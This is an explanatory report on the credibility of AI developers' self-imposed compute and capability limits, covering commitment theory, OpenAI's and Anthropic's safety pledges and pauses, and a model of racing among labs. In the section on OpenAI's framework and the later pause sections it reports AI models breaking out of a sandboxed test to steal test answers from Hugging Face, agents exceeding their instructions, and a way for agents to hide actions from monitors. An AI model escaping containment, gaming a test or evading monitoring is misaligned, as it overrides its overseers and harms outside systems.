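# Credibility of compute and capability limits that a single AI developer accepts in advance

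## What a limit accepted in advance consists of, and when it is credible

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached. In late 2026, the best-known examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer sets a pre-committed limit when it promises not to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power, or not to build models above a certain level of ability, until conditions it names in advance are met. The limit is credible if the people who rely on it have reason to expect the developer to keep it even when breaking it would benefit the developer.

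In September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September 2026, leaves the pace to the companies. It provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

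### Limiting compute and limiting capability

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses. Engineers often measure its use in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model for customers, so a limit on training leaves a developer free to keep selling its existing models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also divides research into capability research, which trains stronger models and looks for better methods, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Training, inference and both kinds of research use the same chips.

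A compute limit restricts an input. Inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, which is most of its appeal. A capability limit restricts the outcome that people actually worry about, but somebody has to test for it. The two come apart more than one might expect. In Gan's model, capability F advances at the speed

φ(F) × C^ε

where C is the compute spent on capability research, ε measures how strongly speed responds to compute, and φ(F) is the productivity of research done with the help of models of capability F. Gan's scenario sets ε at one half, so a developer that cuts its research compute to a quarter only halves its speed. It also has φ rise tenfold between the point where AI automates software engineering and the point where it beats top human experts. A developer that froze its research compute at the start of that stretch would still see capability rise, and rise faster as it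 went. The numbers are assumptions, but capability keeps climbing under a compute freeze for any positive φ.

A compute limit is a proxy, and Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to develop the theory of commitment, thought proxies were often unavoidable. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) he wrote that when nobody can see whether a party has kept its side of a bargain, the terms may have to depend on something visible instead, as when a firm pays a salesman by his sales because it cannot measure his effort. The choice of proxy also determines who bears the uncertainty. Gan finds that rules on the use of compute fix the dates of progress and let the danger vary, while a cap on danger lets the delay vary.

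### The parts of a limit

Suppose a developer called Larch promises not to carry out any training run larger than 10²⁸ FLOP after one of its models completes half of a fixed set of month-long AI research tasks. The limit lasts until an outside assessor certifies that Larch's monitoring catches models that sabotage their own safety tests, or until eighteen months have passed. If Larch breaks the limit, it forfeits $2 billion.

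| Part | What it settles | Larch's version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the developer may not exceed | 10²⁸ FLOP in one training run |
| Trigger | When the limit starts to apply | A model completes half of the research tasks |
| Measure | How anyone knows | An outside laboratory runs the tasks; meters in the data centres count operations |
| Holder | Who relies on the limit or can enforce it | A regulator that receives the readings |
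| Penalty | What a breach costs | $2 billion, which a bank holds until the limit ends |
| Release clause | When, and on whose word, the limit relaxes | The assessor's certificate, or eighteen months |

Real proposals often fill in only some of these rows. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or development until it does. His main example has a trigger (a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction), a measure (a family of tests), and a release condition (users cannot extract the advice, and terrorists cannot steal the model). It leaves the holder and the penalty open, since a company may adopt such a commitment voluntarily or a regulator may enforce it. Several developers' own policies follow the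 same if-then structure.

Loose wording in any row makes the limit less credible. Schelling argued, about threats, that once the forbidden act has happened, carrying out the punishment usually hurts both sides, so both will look for a way to avoid it. If the terms leave room for judgment, they will find one, and everybody can see this beforehand. His example was the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid, which announced in 1950 that it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Because it had never fixed the base amounts, nobody could have told afterwards whether it had cut anything. Larch would have the same problem if it promised to forfeit "an appropriate sum" or left unclear whether two smaller runs that build on each other count as one.

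### Why a sincere promise can fail later

A developer can make such a promise sincerely and still break it. In his lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), Schelling described decisions about which a person wants one thing beforehand and another when the moment arrives. A traveller who would rather sleep, but knows he will want to watch the late film, asks for a hotel room without a television. Other people put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. They are sincere about what they want now, but they expect to want something else later, so they act before their preferences change.

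*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a plan can fail even if nobody's wishes change. For example, a government would prefer that no one build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no levees there. People expect that once houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them. They build, and the army engineers then build the levees. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best when the government made it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. It can happen even if the planner isn't shortsighted. At the start, the planner counts the effect that the later policy will have on what people do now. By the later date people have already acted, so the planner no longer counts that effect.

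Applying this argument to AI developers as well as governments requires a small inference. While people believe Larch's promise, a rival may feel less hurry, a regulator may put off a stricter rule, and cautious researchers may take jobs there. Once they have done so, Larch has gained much of what the promise could bring it, and keeping the promise mostly brings disadvantages. Its managers can then decide, in good faith and with the same values as before, that continuing past the limit is better. Anyone who foresees this will not rely on the promise, so Larch loses the benefit even if it would have kept its word. A binding rule is the standard remedy, but Buol and Vaughan (2003) note in *Rules vs. Discretion* that a reputation for following through can sometimes solve the same problem.

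*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds two complications. It is about whether the United States could credibly promise not to use advanced AI to crush other countries, so it too applies here only by inference. In a "power shift", the actor bound by the promise comes to have far more to gain from breaking it, and a penalty that looks enormous today may then be too small to matter. In a "type shift", the people in charge are replaced or come to want different things. For example, the board that signed Larch's promise may have been replaced by the time the promise has to be honoured.

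### The condition for keeping a limit

Schelling's essay gives an example of a promise that holds. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying more could gain him at most $4,000, so refusing is now in his interest, and he need only show the seller the bet. But, as Schelling points out, the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Bets with many people would make that harder.

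The same comparison underlies the economics of law enforcement. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) starts from the premise that nobody can take obedience for granted. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, takes the expected punishment, as a first approximation, to be its size times its probability: a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction deters like a certain loss of $100. To apply this to a developer, again by inference, let G be its gain from breaking the limit, and let p be the chance that it loses a bond B and suffers other losses L. Breaking the limit is worth G − p(B + L) on average, and keeping it is worth zero by comparison. The developer keeps the limit if

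**G ≤ p(B + L)**

G is everything the developer gains by exceeding the limit rather than keeping it, such as earlier products, a lead over a rival, and work for chips that would otherwise stand idle. B is money or another asset that the developer has put up in advance. L is every other loss from exceeding the limit, including fines, lost customers, departing staff, and a damaged reputation.

The term p is the probability that a breach is both detected and punished. If inspectors would catch a breach eight times in ten, but the holder would act on only half of those findings, p is 0.4. Holders sometimes fail to carry out a threat. Buol and Vaughan describe bank supervisors who might announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets, then spare the bank to avoid the cost of winding it up. Bankers who expect this let their capital run down. A 1991 American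 law replaced much of the supervisors' discretion with responses required when capital falls below set levels.

In an invented example, Larch's G is $1.5 billion, B is $2 billion, L is $0.5 billion and p is one half. The expected loss is $1.25 billion, which is less than G, so Larch breaks the limit. If better inspection raises p to 0.7, the expected loss rises to $1.75 billion and Larch keeps the limit. But if a rival then draws close and G doubles to $3 billion, no amount of inspection will make Larch keep the limit, because even certain punishment would cost it only $2.5 billion.

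The condition simplifies by assuming that the developer is risk-neutral and keeps its gain even if caught. If a caught developer had to delete the model and thereby lost the whole gain, the condition would ease to (1 − p)G ≤ p(B + L), and with a 50% chance of being caught, Larch would keep to the limit even if the gain from breaching it were twice as large. The inequality also has to hold for a breach of every size. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars and so may as well take five thousand. A flat $2 billion forfeit has the same fault, because once Larch exceeds the limit, it has no reason to keep the overrun small. A forfeit that grew with the overrun would give it a reason.

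Most proposals and fears about such limits concern one of the four terms. Competition raises G because, as Gan argues, a racing developer collects the gain from arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Idle compute also raises G. In Gan's scenario, installed compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can retrace the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute, rather than the half it would once have needed. A developer can therefore gain more from a breach the longer the limit lasts. Inspection affects p, bonds affect B, and law and reputation affect L. Law also makes the promise possible, since, in Schelling's phrase, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Reputation affects L only when both the promise and the developer's conduct are public, because an audience has to know both to judge whether the developer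 kept its word.

Technical locks remove the option of breaking the limit. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which the manager cannot open early whatever anyone offers or threatens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar lock for AI chips. A user could commit a chip to a set of rules for a fixed term, could not revoke them during that term, and could prove to others that the commitment was in place. Patell and Guest call measures of this general kind foreclosure guarantees, and distinguish them from "tying hands", which leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. A sound lock holds until its term ends, whether or not the developer would gain by breaking the limit.

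### Holders and reserves

A holder is anyone who relies on the limit or can enforce it: a regulator, rival, investor, customer, employee or allied government. Few holders can affect every term. An employee may notice a breach but have no way to punish it, and a large customer can leave but cannot see inside the data centre. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that in most laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. A promise made under those conditions depends almost entirely on the reputational part of L.

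Keeping a limit and enforcing one both draw on a reserve, which comes in two kinds with different owners. The developer's reserve consists of its lead, its money and its spare compute. The lead is the number of months a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. If Larch has a lead of twelve months, it can pause for nine and remain in front, so G is modest. If its lead is only three months, it would lose first place during the same pause. A pause also uses up money, because the developer has to keep paying for chips and data centres.

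The outsiders' reserve is their leverage over the developer. It consists of permits, contracts, chips or capital they could withhold, and enough time to act before the developer benefits from a breach. The reserve supports p and L, but it can shrink even while the developer keeps its promise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together while their stocks of chips keep growing. At the start, the trailing country would need twelve months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six, which leaves the other country less than half the time to find out and respond.

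## How developers' earlier limits were kept, changed or dropped

AI developers have made public promises about safety since 2023, and the record is most complete for OpenAI and Anthropic. No developer posted a bond for any of the promises described here, and in nearly every case the developer itself judged whether it had kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things they promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run it.)

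The commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House did not limit compute or capability. Because the companies agreed to nearly the same text, though, the commitments offer a rare chance to compare what AI companies promise with what they do. The companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House set up no way of checking whether they did. Within months, OpenAI published its own progress report, in which it counted co-founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as meeting its promise to establish or join a forum on safety standards.

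*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies' compliance, which the White House had not arranged to check. The commitments did not specify how much a company had to do to meet them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest.

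The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent and Google at 77 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

The weakest area was the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give its average score as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be more accurate, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds, which limits the average to about 21 percent. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent. The strongest was the labelling of AI-made audio and images, at 92 percent, though many companies passed only because they don't make models that generate either.

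A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company that kept its promise without publicizing it would still score badly, and there are decent reasons not to publicize how model weights are secured. The scoring was also lenient, because a company got credit for a constructive step even if it also took steps in the opposite direction. Still, the results suggest that companies may more readily keep promises that serve their commercial interests. All sixteen published what their models can do, which is also how they sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

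### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

The same summer, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, according to the summary in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Alignment means making AI systems behave as their makers intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The pledge set a minimum for safety research and no maximum for other uses, but chips used for safety research cannot train a stronger model at the same time.

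The promise was weaker than it looked, because "to date" limited it to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, a fifth of the 2023 stock is 5 percent of the total a year later and a little over 1 percent after two years. OpenAI could therefore have met the literal terms of its promise while giving safety research a shrinking share of its chips.

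Nobody outside the company had a right to see how it divided them. Even an inspector with full access would have had trouble checking the division because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to tell from capability research and can itself advance capability.

The team that was supposed to use the compute lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. OpenAI's own employees were best placed to know whether it was honouring the pledge, but the strongest action they could take was to resign.

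### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic came much closer to a pre-committed limit with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic would pause building stronger models, or delay releasing them, if it could not yet apply the safeguards they required. This applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead of other developers. Outsiders could complain about a change to the policy, but Anthropic's own board decided whether to approve it.

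Anthropic first broke a smaller promise in the same document. It had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would always know the next level's requirements in advance. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its testers thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force that month did not define ASL-4 as the company had promised.

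A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but it lacked the "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also promised in 2023, which were tests to show when a model was approaching that level. The main list of changes on the company's website did not mention that Anthropic had dropped this promise, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find out. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny.

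Version 3, in early 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made Anthropic's own pause depend on its position relative to competitors. An appendix says that if Anthropic has a lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or has used up the lead.

This clause stops holding Anthropic back if the model is safe or if a rival catches up, though a rival catching up has nothing to do with whether the model is safe. If Anthropic is two months ahead, the clause can hold it back for about two months, and Anthropic estimates its own lead.

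Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Supporters of the change added that the political will to slow AI was much weaker than they had hoped in 2023, when a company's policy looked like a first draft of regulation.

Critics replied that the original promise had already drawn talent and money into testing models and refining company policies, and away from campaigning for laws that would slow development directly. If they are right, this is a fair example of time inconsistency, because people acted on the promise before Anthropic revised it. The supporters disputed the size of the effect. They also thought that the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards to match had changed how companies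 behave and had become part of the law in California and Europe.

According to Fortune (2026), California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them from January 2026, but each company still writes its own framework. The newsletter writer thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

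### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework at first barred the release of any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rule to allow the release of "high" risk models with suitable safeguards. According to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, OpenAI also left open the possibility of releasing a "critical" risk model if a competing laboratory had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would adjust to a rival only after confirming that the danger had really changed and announcing the adjustment, and that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

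Both companies' limits now refer to competitors. Anthropic's pause lapses when rivals catch up in capability, whereas OpenAI's requirements can loosen once a rival releases a dangerous system, so a single careless developer could trigger that change.

Reactions to the 2025 revision were mixed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular use). Fortune (2025) reported that he also said he was glad to see the framework updated.

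The first serious dispute about compliance came in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach "high" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against a model that deceives its makers or works against them. OpenAI replied that, under its own wording, those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said this model had not shown.

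The next dispute was about the highest level on the scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research prototype.

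Under the framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at the "critical" level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help; or
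- it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Several outside experts thought the break-in met the definition. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said the case looked "awfully like" a critical one. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the definition was probably met, since the models had worked alone over a weekend and had chained several unknown flaws together. But he thought OpenAI could argue otherwise, because "all severity levels" might require a worse flaw than any the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

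That argument works only for the first test. The second test does not mention severity, so any dispute over it would have to be about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new. On the published facts, the critics' case looks stronger under the second test.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the standard. It said on 28 July that it had shut down the prototype and would review the matter under the framework after its investigation. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical capability in a different model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. It repeated in the same post that GPT-5.6 Sol was only "high" and gave no level for the prototype.

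Even with Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal work that did not yet meet tighter security rules. "Cannot rule out" may not mean the same as "has reached", and the framework's wording let OpenAI decide how much the difference mattered. The condition for lifting the pause was also loose, because read literally it let OpenAI resume once it had written down what adequate safeguards would be.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth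 as much computing power as the computation being monitored. It later described the pause as carrying out an existing commitment.

At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the commitment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on the way because, OpenAI said, the old one did not reflect what future models could do or the settings in which they would run. That may well be true, since the framework covered releasing a model far more fully than testing one, and the July break-in happened during a test. But OpenAI also began changing its rules within weeks of a model coming near the highest threshold in them.

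### Pauses and proposals from August to November 2026

Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI's August pause. It had said a few days earlier that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 2 September, Anthropic had also paused some training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

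OpenAI paused training again later that month. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again in future. The American government had more power than any other outsider to hold OpenAI to this, but President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

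Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* implies that the pause began around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it. Accounts also differ on the reason. In October OpenAI linked the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Perhaps the company stopped some work first and the rest later, but outsiders could not find out.

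The pause led to security fixes. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, and they escaped through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed. Nobody outside the company confirmed that the fixes were enough. In a separate review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found, among other weaknesses, a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

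In November OpenAI's leaders moved from pauses to limits. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed measuring models' progress using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal was for an agreement among laboratories, so it did not commit OpenAI to stopping at any limit on its own.

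In Anthropic's announcement the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its own next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

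Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between finishing a new frontier model and using it to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to stop each model from starting work on its successor immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended in the same essay. He said Anthropic might lengthen the period. He credited the delay with freeing staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

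The strongest objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check its claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date, that none will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The waiting period has a similar weakness, because alignment and security work is exempt and Anthropic decides which work counts as exempt and which as capability research.

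Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before first selling shares to the public in November. It told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. The prospectus presented this as a risk to the business, and the public read about it five weeks later as a safety measure.

The prospectus makes the promise more believable in one respect. A company that misleads investors in such a document can face legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did move something, as Tech Trenches concedes. But that only supports the statement about what Anthropic has already done, and doesn't oblige it to wait beyond January if its safety work is unfinished.

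How much Anthropic lost by the delay is also uncertain. It kept releasing products during the autumn. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the six-week delay. Anthropic may have lost more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, which it had not promised anyone it would do. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

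Outside evaluators who work inside a company could in principle check whether it keeps its limits. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to give such evaluators the same access as employees. In practice, according to thezvi, the evaluators have had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

### Which features of a promise survived pressure

When a promise became inconvenient, the developer usually changed the text. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, then made its commitment to pause depend on its lead over competitors. OpenAI dropped its rule against releasing anything above medium risk, and it began rewriting its framework as Astra approached the top threshold. The developers gave reasons for each change, and some of them were good. But a limit that a developer can amend alone binds it only until it prefers a different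 one, however carefully the rest is drafted. The only penalty for these amendments was some bad press. If the penalty for amending a limit is smaller than the penalty for breaching it, the inequality for keeping a limit has to hold for amendments too.

Exact numbers helped less than one might expect. The 20 percent pledge came to little because nobody with power over OpenAI could see the compute or demand it. Vague wording did visible damage in the disputes over "in conjunction with" and "all severity levels", where the company's critics could make their case but nobody could rule on it.

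The developers did carry out short stops whose end they chose themselves. OpenAI paused twice, for two weeks and for 11 days, and Anthropic's delay is due to last at least six weeks. These stops required real sacrifices. But both of OpenAI's pauses came just after embarrassing incidents, while lawmakers and the press were watching. A company with no framework might also have paused for two weeks after its models broke into another firm. Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether a framework makes a difference, since Anthropic says no incident prompted it, but it won't end until January 2027 at the earliest.

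This evidence comes from perhaps half a dozen promises made over little more than three years, most of them by two companies that watch and copy each other. Broken promises also attract more reporting than kept ones. No developer in the record had posted a bond, locked its chips or let an outsider decide when a limit ended, so no case yet shows whether any of these measures would have made a difference.

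## Why competition gives a single developer reason to break its limit

Anthropic and OpenAI both make allowance for rivals in their limits, and people at the leading laboratories say openly that they feel unable to stop alone. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) sets out to explain that exchange. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was warning that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

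This predicament is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, including in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. The strength of the temptation depends on how dangerous speed is and how much a developer earns by arriving early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) works this out for one set of assumptions.

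### Compute, hazard and the prize

The model covers several developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses the share x of its compute that goes to capability research and keeps it fixed throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. Every developer's compute doubles every six months.

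At a research share of 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25 percent adds only about four months, because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more chips.

Catastrophe here means a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. Its hazard is the rate per month at which it happens if it has not happened yet, and it has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up with every month. "Step hazard" comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it builds up with every advance. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which shrinks both:

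hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the 5 percent share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

Delay therefore adds months of exposure, but it also lets a developer know more about safety when it reaches each new level. Gan combines these opposite effects in V, the "value of a month", which measures how much one more month of delay lowers H. If V is 2 percent a month, another month of delay lowers H by 0.02. In the main scenario, V falls as developers slow down, because the early months of delay remove the most hazard.

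A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. If they survive, each has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. A developer's chance of winning is

p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers)

where T is the month in which a developer finishes the takeoff period, and κ measures how much the prize depends on finishing early. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

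A developer's payoff multiplies its chance of survival, a discount for waiting, and what it expects to own at the end:

**payoff = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)**

The average runs over all N developers, because each contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard. The monthly discount rate r is 0.25 percent.

### When a developer accepts one more month

Suppose first that a common rule makes every developer wait a month longer. Cumulative hazard falls by V. Everyone's payoff arrives a month later, which costs r. Nobody's odds of winning change, because nobody has moved relative to anyone else. The month is worth accepting if

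**V ≥ r**

Now suppose one developer waits while the others carry on. It controls only one Nth of the hazard, so the hazard that threatens it falls by V/N. It still pays r for the delay, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize. Starting level with its rivals, it has a chance of 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(N−1)/N². To compare this with the other terms, one multiplies it by the prize Π and divides by what the developer expects to own, Π/N + B. The result is κ(N−1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The developer accepts the month if V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

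**V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π**

With three developers and π at one half, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25 percent plus 7.5 percent × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3. Under a common rule, it is 0.25 percent. If another month's delay would lower cumulative hazard by 2 percent, all three developers would vote for a rule imposing it, but each would refuse to delay alone.

| Arrangement | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
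|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

At the assumed rate, compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end even a research share of 0.06 percent amounts to more compute than a developer's entire stock at the start.

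The developers race partly because each ignores most of the hazard it creates and partly because each wants the prize for speed. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each developer first has to count all the hazard from its own research, removing the prize afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The two causes multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to calculate how much of the gap is due to each.

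More competitors make the race faster. Two developers would put 11 percent of their compute into research, and four would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same tendency in a model where firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms in that model, they race even though the value to them of reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is negative on average.

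*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that if a catastrophe would hurt the developer that waits exactly as much as the one that goes ahead, the harm cancels out when a developer compares the two choices. Making the catastrophe worse then deters nobody. In Gan's model, a developer's caution reduces the danger to itself by V/N, so fear of a catastrophe still deters it somewhat. Tan's assumption fits better if a rival's reckless system would cause the disaster anyway.

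### What one developer's limit achieves

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three developers commits to a lower research share and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one developer restrained | Risk with the same rule for all | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
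| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

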